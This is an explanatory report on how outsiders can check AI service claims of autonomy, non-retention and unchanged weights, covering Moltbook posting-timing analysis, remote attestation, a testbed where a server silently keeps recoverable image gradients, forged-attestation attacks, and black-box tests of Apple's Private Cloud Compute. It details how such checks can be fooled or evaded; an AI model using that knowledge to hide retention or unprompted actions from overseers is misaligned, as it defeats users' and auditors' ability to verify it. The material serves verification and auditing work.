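Sometimes an outsider can see only what an agent publishes and when. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provided a large sample. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program with a scheduler called a heartbeat that wakes the agent at set intervals. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, and that a person prompting it by hand would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

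CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (mean gap).

Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li could not classify 82% of all agents because they had posted too little.

But irregular timing is weak evidence of a human. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The gaps between posts then follow a geometric distribution with a CoV of √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its wakings. If it posts on a quarter of them, the CoV is 0.87 with no human involved. Outages distort the measure even more. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give a CoV of about 1.4, which would count as human influence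 unless the analyst removed the long gap.

Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and Li's main evidence that the method works comes from the restart. The platform had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which is consistent with attentive owners returning first. But Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains the rise by saying that these agents needed no manual reconfiguration. The two explanations cannot both be right, because the first depends on every agent having to be reconnected by hand. The study also included no agents whose posts were known to be prompted or automatic, so the method's error rate is unknown.

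*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted irregularly, yet at speeds that indicate automation. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) concludes that regular timing can prove automation, but irregular timing does not prove that a human was involved. A tester can therefore use timing to find a scheduler, but not to rule one out.

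Timing also cannot show who asked for a post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that human owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. Agents also take instructions from Moltbook. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the heartbeat wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, and the agent then downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook's server and carries them out. When Moltbook redesigned the list in March, the daily number of posts halved. An owner who inspected the scheduler would have learned when the agent wakes, but not what Moltbook would tell it to do the following month.

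### Systems that are non-agentic by design

LawZero's planned non-agentic AI, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the safest form of AI is strictly non-agentic. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal argument centered on a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed set of data. Its developers must never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects of its predictions in the world. This rule forbids training on users' reactions, as Cursor has done with Composer.

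The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C should both be small, but they do not measure either for a working system. The proof takes a few lines once the reader accepts that C has a limit, so the case depends on their arguments that R and C are small.

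The theorem does not cover prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a system reads) or deliberate misuse. LawZero acknowledges that the theorem also does not cover agents built on top of the predictor. If a company wrote a program that used the predictor every morning to find which email would sell most, and then sent it, the whole system would be an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one component of a system that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

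An outsider might try to test for goals directly. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it optimises for that goal. A mouse that always turns toward the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by measuring how far a model uses its capabilities toward a given goal.

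These tests can show that a system pursues a particular goal in a particular setting, but not that it has no goals, because the tester has to name the goal first. A mouse that ignores the cheese in a maze may be looking for the exit. Rajcic and Søgaard add that if the maze contains no cheese, a search for it looks the same as random wandering. It is also unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or to stop being hungry. Other researchers train classifiers on a model's internal activations, but they still have to decide which training examples count as goal-directed.

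Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A buyer can still learn something from a positive result on a narrower test, such as one that checks whether an assistant steers pupils toward longer chats. But a low score would not support the assurance that a system acts only on request, because a program without goals can still act unprompted, as a simple reminder program does when it sends messages all day. A strongly goal-directed agent may also wait for every instruction.

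### Records of human control in weapons

Developers of a weapon system may claim that a human makes every decision to attack. Inspecting the weapon cannot confirm this, because a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may have identical hardware. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They called it "virtually impossible" to verify that the software contains no autonomous option. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that armed forces would consider a code inspection much too intrusive, and could quickly upload a different version afterwards.

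Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose to check individual attacks after they have happened:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon records its own firing. The state keeps both records.
2. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the station's record and the time of the command. The station sends these to another glass box on the weapon, which also logs the time of firing.
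3. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the operation.
4. Months later, the organisation selects attacks at random or on suspicion, requests the full records and checks them against the fingerprints.

The fingerprints would expose any later change to a record. The command must also come before the firing, or it could not have caused the attack.

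The fingerprints cannot show how much the human decided. An operator might approve in a second whatever target the computer proposed, and the record would still contain a valid command. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more groups than the operators could control. A state might also use a weapon it never registered, which inspectors would have to discover by other means, such as witnesses. The scheme still needs development and testing, and Altmann calls for a systematic study of how states might cheat.

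A similar record could help a company that lets an agent handle its payments. The agent's maker would log each payment with the request that led to it, and send the company a fingerprint of the log every day. The maker could not then invent a request weeks later to explain a disputed payment. If the maker left a payment out of the log, the company could find it by comparing the log with its bank statement.

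## What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation identifies the program that wrote a log, even if the examiner has no physical access to the machine. A fingerprint of the log shows only that nobody has altered it after the fingerprint was taken. Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. If the homework assistant's model host used such machines, the maker's software could require a signed report of what was running on them before sending a pupil's question.

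### From the hardware key to the encrypted question

Cohere sells language models to businesses and offers to run them on protected machines. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a customer's software checks such a machine. With some variation between chip makers, the steps are:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and vouches for the matching public key. Nvidia does the same for its GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.
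2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of what it loads, including the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model. This fingerprint is the measurement. If anything in the loaded software differs, so does the measurement.
3. The protected area generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
4. The customer's software sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, as a challenge.
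5. The machine returns a report, signed with the hardware key, that covers the measurement, the security settings, the public encryption key and the nonce.
6. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the nonce is its own and that debugging is off, and compares the measurement with the approved ones. A transparency log, a public list that anyone can read and nobody can rewrite, records each approved release.
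7. Only if every check passes does the customer's software encrypt the question with the attested public key and send it.

Apple's devices likewise hold back the key to a request until the server has passed such checks.

Each check prevents a particular deception. Without the nonce, an operator could present a report from before it changed the software. Without the public key in the signed report, it could show a genuine machine's report while the customer encrypted the question for a different machine. Without the log, a developer could approve a special version for one customer without anyone else seeing it.

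On AMD machines, the customer's own software checks the attestation report. On Intel machines, a service run by Intel checks it and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes, so the customer relies on that service as well as on Intel's chip.

Tying the attestation report to the encrypted connection has proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the web's standard encryption. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none ruled out a client checking a genuine server but sending its data to another one. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp is among the affected products. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is now adding formal verification to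 its work on the protocol.

### What the evidence has to cover

A report covers only what the hardware measured, so the school has to compare it with the state inventory.

| Part | What the evidence has to show | Assurance it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | The measurement includes every program that handles users' text or can start the model | All three |
| GPU | The chip is genuine, runs in its protected mode and belongs to the attested machine | No memory, no learning |
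| Model weights | Their fingerprint, including any adapters, matches the announced version | No learning |
| Configuration | The measurement includes feature flags, log settings and the system prompt | All three |
| Storage | The machine has no lasting storage, or discards the key to it after each session | No memory; no learning, if stored text feeds later training |
| Outgoing connections | Text and commands can go only to listed destinations | All three |

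A measurement at start-up shows which weights the machine loaded then. It supports W(0) but not W(t), because the machine could load different weights later if its code allows that. The examiner therefore needs either a new measurement each time the machine loads weights, or evidence that the measured code cannot replace or alter the loaded weights.

Attestation helps least in checking the claim that a system does not act on its own. The attested machine that runs the model might contain no scheduler, while an unattested server at the developer sends it a request every Friday at four. The attested machine cannot distinguish that request from a pupil's. To support the claim, attestation would have to cover every program that can call the model, or the attested software would have to accept only requests signed on a user's device.

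The same boundary limits what attestation shows about pupils' text. In Cohere's design, software on the customer's side encrypts the text, and here the customer is the homework assistant's maker. The maker's servers would therefore receive every question in readable form, and they could keep copies without affecting the host's report.

### Two approved programs and 27 photographs

Even complete coverage leaves a gap, because attestation identifies a program and does not certify what the program does. Suppose B is a program, m(B) its measurement and L the set of measurements in the transparency log. The client's rule is then

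accept B if the signed report of m(B) is valid and m(B) is in L.

This rule does not concern storing or learning. Haldar, Chandra and Franz wrote in 2004 that "cryptography is good at certifying entities" but not at certifying behavior.

Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated the gap in November in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. They started with Apple Reference Image, a service that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone uploads the encrypted raw image, and an attested program in Apple's cloud has to decrypt it to produce the finished picture. They asked whether attestation could prove that such a program neither learns from the picture nor keeps any information from it.

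They built a local testbed with two small servers and a client, because outside researchers cannot run their own programs on Apple's servers. They used a software key in place of the one in the chip, and a signed list of measurements in place of the transparency log. Both servers resized each photograph, re-encoded it as a JPEG file and returned it. The second server also ran one training step of a small neural network on a 64 × 64 copy of the photograph and saved part of the gradient, the numbers a training program uses to adjust each weight.

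Each server returned 27 public-domain photographs to the client. Both servers passed every check, and the two sets of files were identical byte for byte. As a control, Husain and Nguyen removed the second server's measurement from the log, and the client rejected that server. In five repetitions, the second server's median response was between 0 and 2.1 milliseconds slower than the first's. Precise timing by the client might detect such a difference, but it would not show the cause.

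The saved gradient took up about 48 KB per photograph, and the 64 × 64 copy could be recovered from it by division. Let x be the list of pixel values that enters a neuron in the network's first layer, w the neuron's weights and b its bias, a constant added to the sum. The neuron computes z = w·x + b. If E is the network's error, the rules of calculus give

∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂z) x and ∂E/∂b = ∂E/∂z,

so x = (∂E/∂w) / (∂E/∂b), provided the bias gradient is not zero. For example, if the gradient is 0.04 for one pixel's weight and 0.05 for the bias, the pixel's value was 0.8. The file needs one four-byte number for each pixel in each of three colours, and 64 × 64 × 3 × 4 bytes is 48 KB. Across all 27 photographs, no pixel was off by more than 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error.

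A company that kept such gradients could truthfully say that it had deleted every photograph, but it would still have retained the photographs under the definition of retention used for the homework assistant. A canary test would not have distinguished the two servers either, because their outputs were the same.

The experiment is not evidence that Apple trains on these photographs or keeps them, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that it does. The client was also bound to accept both servers, because the researchers had put both measurements in the log themselves. The experiment is more informative about the time and storage that saving a gradient requires. With files of 1 to 94 MB, computing and saving the gradient added 3 to 57 milliseconds, which was less than 7% of the processing time for all but the smallest files. A gradient for a 512 × 512 copy took up 3 MB. At full resolution, the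 gradient was about 16 times as large as the JPEG.

Exact recovery also required each gradient to come from a single photograph and the network's first layer to be of a type that allows the division. Training programs usually average gradients over many examples, and dividing such an average gives only a weighted blend of the pictures.

### When the measured code is public

The client in the experiment could have told the two servers apart by their measurements, but its rule accepted any approved release. A stricter client could accept only measurements that match source code independent reviewers have read. Anyone reading the second server's source would have found the lines that compute the gradient and write it to disk.

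Cohere answers the objection the same way. It acknowledges in its documentation that the code inside the protected area can see customers' text, so the code has to be trustworthy. Cohere says the code is open source and reproducibly built, so outsiders can match it to the measurement. The argument has three steps: the machine runs software with measurement m, this source code produces measurement m, and reviewers found nothing in the source code that stores users' text. If all three hold, the software's identity supports a conclusion about its behavior.

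The log has some value even before anyone reads the code. If the developer also publishes the software, a dishonest release stays on public record, and an examiner could discover it years later. A developer who wanted to cheat would run that risk with every release.

The third step is the weakest. Husain and Nguyen point out that reviewers must examine configuration, model weights, tools, storage and outgoing connections as well as ordinary code. Reviewers can't read billions of weights the way they read source code, and a neural network can react to particular inputs in ways the source code doesn't show. Each new release also needs a new review. If the model host updates its software every week and each review takes a month, the client must either run old versions or accept unreviewed software.

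### Attesting to a property

An attestation can also cover what a program did with particular data. In PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the protected machine fingerprints the inputs and outputs of an operation and includes the fingerprints in the signed report. A verifier compares them with reference values from a trusted authority, without needing to see the data or the model.

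For a chat, the report covers the question, the reply, the model and the session history. If the fingerprinted history contains only the current session and the measured code gives the model no other text, then nothing from an earlier session influenced the reply, which supports the no-memory assurance. The model's fingerprint also gives evidence about W(t) at the time of each attested session, not only at start-up.

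Reports can also show that a fine-tuned model came from a particular base model, dataset and settings. An examiner could use them to confirm that pupils' essays were not in the dataset used to fine-tune the current model. The developer could still have trained another model on those essays.

The time PAL\*M adds depends mostly on how long it takes to fingerprint the weights, which was about 27 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the three models tested, PAL\*M accounted for 4% to 11% of the total time in sessions of 50 prompts, and 46% to 66% when a single prompt had its own report. In the single-prompt case, the total time for the Llama model rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. For fine-tuning, the share was at most 2.3%. These figures exclude any time added by the trusted execution environment itself, because the baseline also ran in one.

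PAL\*M would not necessarily have exposed the server that kept gradients, because a report that a certain picture led to a certain JPEG is true of both servers. The reviewers would still have to read the measured code to find out what else it did with the picture.

### Limits on storage and connections

Husain and Nguyen recommend giving the program only the temporary memory it needs, and switching off lasting storage and outgoing connections unless they are necessary and an independent party has audited them. If the measured system enforces these limits, reviewers can concentrate on the software that enforces them, which is usually much smaller than the program it confines.

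The second server in the experiment would then have had no disk to store its gradients on. It could still have held them in memory until the next restart, so the system would also have to clear the memory after each request.

Such limits on network connections are also the best support attestation can give to the claim that a system does not act on its own. A machine that can only answer incoming requests cannot email a teacher, whatever its code or weights contain. But an assistant that searches the web or sends reminders needs outgoing connections. The limit for such a product can only be a list of permitted destinations, and the assistant could still send an unrequested message through a permitted mail server.

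### Signed receipts for single requests

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard receipt that a protected machine would sign for each request, which could help a school settle a dispute months after a conversation. The receipt would contain fingerprints of the model, the request and the reply, along with the machine's measurements and a link to its attestation report. The proposal is a draft from July 2026 and has not been adopted as a standard.

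With such a receipt, a school that had saved a pupil's question and the reply could recompute both fingerprints and show that neither text had changed. It could also compare the model's fingerprint with the one from the previous term. But that fingerprint only identifies the model's files, so it would stay the same if software quantized the weights after loading them.

Tsyrulnikov sorts the entries by how a verifier can confirm them. At least 11 of the 18 possible entries rest only on the program's own statement, including the time, the peak memory use and whether the machine is in production mode. The signature proves that the program made these statements, but a dishonest program can sign false ones. The draft also excludes GPU attestation and says that a receipt does not prove data deletion.

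Receipts are also weak evidence that a system does not act on its own, because the examiner sees only the receipts that somebody submits. A program that acted unprompted might not issue a receipt, or its operator could withhold it. Even an unbroken series of receipt numbers would not prove that the set was complete.

Phala provides receipts for a service that forwards prompts to models in trusted execution environments. Each receipt points to a record of the session that served the reply, in which every claim has the status "asserted", "refuted" or "unknown". According to Phala's documentation, the origin of the model's weights is "not generally proven", and customers should treat "unknown" as unproven. Zero data retention is "a separate property" that the customer has to request with its own setting. Phala also says that a valid GPU attestation does not by itself prove which weights or software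 the provider used, or that the GPU belongs to the attested machine.

A customer could therefore hold a valid receipt from genuine hardware and still have no proof that the provider deleted the prompt or ran the announced weights. The homework assistant's maker would have to look up each claim in the record before passing any assurance on to schools. Ordinary client software does not do this for every reply, so the maker would need one of Phala's verification programs.

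### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that it ran a computation correctly, without revealing the secret data involved. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker's key. A model host could publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights at release, then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. This would support the claim that the weights had not changed, even if the host owned the hardware and could tamper with it.

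The obstacle is computing time. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which proving one training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network much smaller than current language models, took about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Proving a single chat reply is a different task, so this figure does not show how long that would take. But in November 2026 Husain and Nguyen still described efficient proofs for neural networks and image processing as requiring a lot of computation.

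Even if proofs took less computation, they would show only that the host computed the reply correctly, not that it made no copy of the question. The host has the text and can keep it unless the question stays encrypted throughout or the model runs on the user's own device.

### Trust in the chips and in whoever holds them

Every method above except zero-knowledge proofs assumes that nobody can extract the hardware key or break into the protected area. In September and October 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on major platforms. SecurityWeek reports that the October attack affected current Intel and AMD technology and, through it, Nvidia's GPU attestation. Someone with physical access to a server could make false reports pass standard verification.

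The vendors did not promise a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and planned no mitigations. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Chip makers' guarantees do not cover attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. A developer that owns its servers has this access, and the developer is the party whose claims are being checked. A developer that rents servers from a large cloud company would need help from that company or from an insider there. The examiner therefore has to know who holds the machine, and an ordinary attestation report may not show this.

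*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of a company that builds on this hardware, compares the main cloud providers on this point. Google's standard protected machines came with no signed statement that they were in a Google data center. Microsoft provided one, but customers could not confirm that the Microsoft software running beneath their own matched its published source code. Amazon signs the entire report for its Nitro system, so the customer has to trust Amazon.

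Intel has since published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The scheme's tools had not shipped when that comparison appeared. With it, a school would know which company it had to trust with the machine, but the machine would be no more resistant to physical attack.

Two papers published in September 2026 reported more ways to forge attestation. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reported another physical attack on Intel and AMD systems, which could forge attestation on TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines. *Mior* (2026) reported that attackers could forge AMD attestation reports without physical access.

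Vendors fix many faults in firmware. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released updates for high-severity flaws in TDX. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process after which attestation checks can take account of whether a machine has the updated components. But the client has to act on that information. Phala marks the claim that a machine is up to date as "refuted" if its components are old, but lets the customer decide whether to reject the machine.

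Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel will drop SGX, its older technology for protecting individual programs, after the next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. Support for existing SGX machines will continue into the early 2030s. An examiner who relies on attestation should therefore record with each measurement the processor model, its patch level and the company that holds the machine, so that a later reader can tell whether a newly published flaw affects the evidence.

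## Private Cloud Compute as a worked case

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's cloud service for AI requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's 2024 announcement of the service, *Private Cloud Compute*, promises that "no user data is retained in any form after the response is returned". A single request kept after the response would refute this claim about retention. Apple has also opened much of the system to outsiders, so PCC is a good test of how far they can check such a claim.

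### The five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the service:

1. **Stateless computation.** PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, including in logs or for debugging.
2. **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits have to secure the promises, without relying on outside components such as the load balancers that distribute requests.
3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
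4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker can't go after one user's data without attacking the whole system.
5. **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live service runs the same software.

The first requirement is the assurance itself, and the other four are meant to give outsiders reasons to believe it.

After a PCC server answers a request, the program that ran the model deletes the request's data. Apple also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle users' data, in case something remains there by mistake. Anything left on the disk becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the server's security chip creates a new random encryption key each time and never saves it. The servers have no remote shell, through which staff could log in, and no general-purpose logging. Only predefined logs and metrics can leave them.

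These protections differ in strength. The hardware makes the disk unreadable after a restart, but between restarts each request is deleted only if the software works as Apple intended. To check the claim, an outsider therefore has to examine that software.

### What Apple opened to inspection

PCC uses remote attestation and a public transparency log so that a user's device sends its request only to servers running a listed release. Apple promised to publish the software as compiled images within 90 days of the log entry. Devices may therefore send requests to servers running a release for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it.

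In October 2024, Apple published *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* along with a security guide and a virtual research environment that runs the server software on a Mac. An examiner could send a distinctive sentence through this virtual server, wait for the answer, and then search the disk and memory for the sentence, which is not possible in a black-box test. The result would not fully apply to the live service, because Apple adapted the boot process and the kernel (the core of the operating system) for the virtual version, which runs demonstration models.

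Apple also released the source code of some components under a limited-use licence. One filters the logs that can leave a server, so it bears directly on retention. Another runs on the user's device and checks the attestation.

Finally, Apple offered rewards of up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code, up to $250,000 for obtaining a user's request data outside the protected boundary, and up to $50,000 for an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration error. If no claims succeeded, that would be weak evidence of safety, since nobody outside Apple knows how many people have looked for flaws.

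### More than 40,000 requests

In the most detailed independent test so far, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) began by reverse-engineering the client, the part of the system that runs on Apple devices. They switched off the system protections on a Mac mini, recorded the messages its background programs exchanged while it summarised a note, and then confirmed that a research iPhone used the same implementation.

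The client did use Apple's published protocol. The researchers also found that the operating system automatically selects which requests go to the cloud, without notifying the user, and has no setting to restrict it to local models. For example, proofreading stayed on the device, while summarising a text used PCC.

PCC had no interface for outside programs at the time, so the researchers wrote a chat program that communicated directly with the client. A device also needs a "token granting token", a credential that shows it may use PCC. Apple limited each one to about 1,000 requests a day, so the team collected them from several devices in its laboratory. In a talk in June 2026, Dittmar and colleagues reported totals of more than 40,000 requests, more than 60 granting tokens and about 20 hours of continuous testing.

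The benchmark requests were multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of general knowledge, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The researchers ran them between December 2025 and early March 2026.

An ordinary chat program sends the earlier conversation along with each new question, but this one deliberately left it out. If an answer had drawn on an earlier question, the information would have had to come from Apple's side, suggesting that the servers were storing requests. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the responses were "state independent". They also reran selected requests to check whether the model had changed, and got the same results throughout the period, although Apple and Google had announced a new model in January.

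### What state independence supports

The result is evidence that past requests had no visible effect on later answers, but its strength is hard to quantify. If each of 40,000 independent requests could have revealed a memory and none did, the rule of three would limit the rate of recall to 3/40,000, or less than 0.01%. But the answer to a multiple-choice question can show little trace of earlier requests, and Dittmar and colleagues do not report planting canaries with matched controls. They also used more than 60 granting tokens. If memory were tied to a token, the system would have treated the researchers as dozens of separate users, and each request could have drawn on only a small part of what they had sent.

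The finding about the model has a similar limit. Switching to a very different model would probably have changed some answers, but a small weight update could leave every chosen option the same. If a service provides logprobs, tracking them would be a more sensitive test.

The test also cannot detect silent storage. Like the server that saved gradients in Husain and Nguyen's testbed, a PCC server could have copied every request without changing any of the 40,000 answers. Evidence against silent storage has to come from the published images and from attestation that the live servers run them.

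Few outsiders seem to have used the images for this purpose. Dittmar and colleagues knew of no deep research on the service by anyone but Apple. They mention only two outside uses of the virtual research environment, debugging Apple's bootloader and running a virtual iPhone, and neither involves looking for stored requests.

A proper canary test has since become easier to run. According to Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* (2026), developers whose apps have fewer than two million downloads can now apply to use the PCC model. A tester with such an app could run the test without disabling any protections on the device.

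### Where the live service differed from the published design

PCC uses tokens to control access without identifying the user. The device exchanges its granting token for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. Apple uses blind signatures to sign a token without seeing its contents, so it cannot link the token to the account that received it. Dittmar and colleagues altered the tokens to find out which checks the servers really made.

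| Change to the tokens | Response of the live service |
|---|---|
| Swapped in tokens from another Mac | Accepted, even when only one of the two kinds came from the other Mac |
| Used expired one-time tokens | Rejected |
| Used the same one-time token again | Accepted between two and five times |
| Blanked the whole granting token | Rejected |
| Blanked only its type, random number and signature | Accepted |

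The first result contradicts Apple's documentation, which describes a check that each one-time token came from the granting token sent with it. The last contradicts Apple's published source code, which verifies the signature on the granting token. The live service accepted a blank one, so the researchers inferred that the check exists but is not active. An attacker would still need a valid one-time token to make a request.

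The inactive check matters less as a security flaw than as evidence that the published source code may not show what PCC does. Someone who read only the source would have concluded that PCC verifies these signatures. Apple does not offer reproducible builds of PCC, so outsiders can't match the source to the software on the servers. Similarly, finding source code that deletes each request would not prove that the live service runs that code. The compiled images are better evidence, but they are slow to read because Apple has removed the symbols, the names programmers give to parts of a program.

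Another finding concerns the link between requests. Each one-time token contains a nonce, which the device should compute as

nonce = SHA256(granting token, salt),

where SHA256 is a standard fingerprint function and the salt is a value stored with the one-time token. Anyone who has the granting token, the salt and the one-time token can repeat the calculation and see that they belong together. Applied to several requests, this reveals which of them came from the same device, though not whose device it is. Apple limits the risk by giving all three items only to the server that processes the request. The protection against linking therefore depends partly on the promise not to retain anything, because a server that kept the tokens could sort its past requests by device.

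None of these findings shows that Apple stored a request. The researchers reported the flaws to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

### Inference without training

The security firm Trail of Bits raised a different limit in *PCC*, in the week of Apple's announcement and before any code was available. It argued that a service can be stateless if it only runs a finished model (inference), but not if it also trains one. Training leaves information from the data in the weights, even after the server deletes the data.

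Apple's post discusses only inference, and its rule that user data be used only to answer the request would rule out training on it. Trail of Bits still wanted Apple to say whether it would ever use PCC for training. The answers did not change from December to March, which makes frequent, substantial updates unlikely, but this can't show whether anyone saved requests to train a later model.

Trail of Bits also pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. On Apple's own servers, the company that makes the promise also builds the chip, writes the software and vouches for both. An observer unaffiliated with Apple does monitor the checks on new servers, and Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), issued with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers the PCC provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026. That report is more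 relevant to which machines join the service than to what they do with a request.

Users also rely on the relay that hides their internet addresses from Apple. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay's operators and notes that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and steer that user's requests to a compromised server.

### The extension to Google Cloud

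In June 2026 Apple began running PCC outside its own data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that new workloads, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents, run on Google Cloud with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. The models behind them build on Google's Gemini technology. Dittmar and colleagues had finished their tests months earlier, so their results don't apply to these models or machines.

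The five requirements are the same, but Apple has added protections for hardware it doesn't own. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation has at least two roots of trust (the chips or keys on which all later checks depend) from independent vendors. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machines, Nvidia's technology protects data on the GPU, and Google's Titan chip checks how the machine starts. Apple and Google also wrote an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it.

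More vendors can make the system either safer or riskier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating any one vendor's protection, independently of the others. An attacker who must defeat two particular vendors succeeds with a probability of 0.01², or 0.01%. But if a failure at any one of four vendors were enough to expose the data, the probability would be

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

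Apple's rule about two roots is meant to create the first situation. An examiner has to find out which components the rule covers, because the second calculation applies wherever a single vendor's failure is enough.

The move also changes who has physical access to the machines. Apple would now need Google's help to tamper with a server, which helps anyone checking Apple's promise. But Google has the machines and makes the Titan chip, so if Titan is one of the two roots for a component, Google would have to defeat only the other. This is a practical concern because De Meulemeester and colleagues have demonstrated a physical attack on Intel's TDX. Apple says it does not rely solely on such technologies to stop attacks by people with privileged access, but a user would have to find out whether Apple's other protections stop this attack.

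Apple wrote that the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the summer. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reported at the launch that Apple's Craig Federighi made a less qualified public promise that data is never stored.

InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers continued to run in parallel, and that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved. Apple promised to publish all the binaries, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year. As of early December 2026, Apple does not appear to have announced that all the protections are in place. Until it does, outsiders can accept that the Google Cloud version uses the design, but they can't assume it has every protection the design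 includes.

### Outside reviews of WhatsApp's and Google's services

Before launch, Meta commissioned a review of Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries for WhatsApp. The review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of high severity. One of the eight was that outsiders could not reproduce the software images, a weakness PCC shares.

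Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how several of the flaws would have defeated attestation. The system loaded a file of settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that loaded extra code, which could have logged every message while the attestation remained valid. Another flaw let an attacker reuse an old attestation report, because the report contained no nonce from the client.

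Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly. The eight it left open were all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits expects other services to repeat these mistakes. An examiner of PCC on Google Cloud should therefore ask for a list of everything the software loads after the measurement.

The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's comparable service (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). The review excluded the underlying AMD platform and the phone apps. Its most notable findings included a timing weakness in the relay that might reveal users' identities under particular conditions, though the reviewers considered it hard to exploit.

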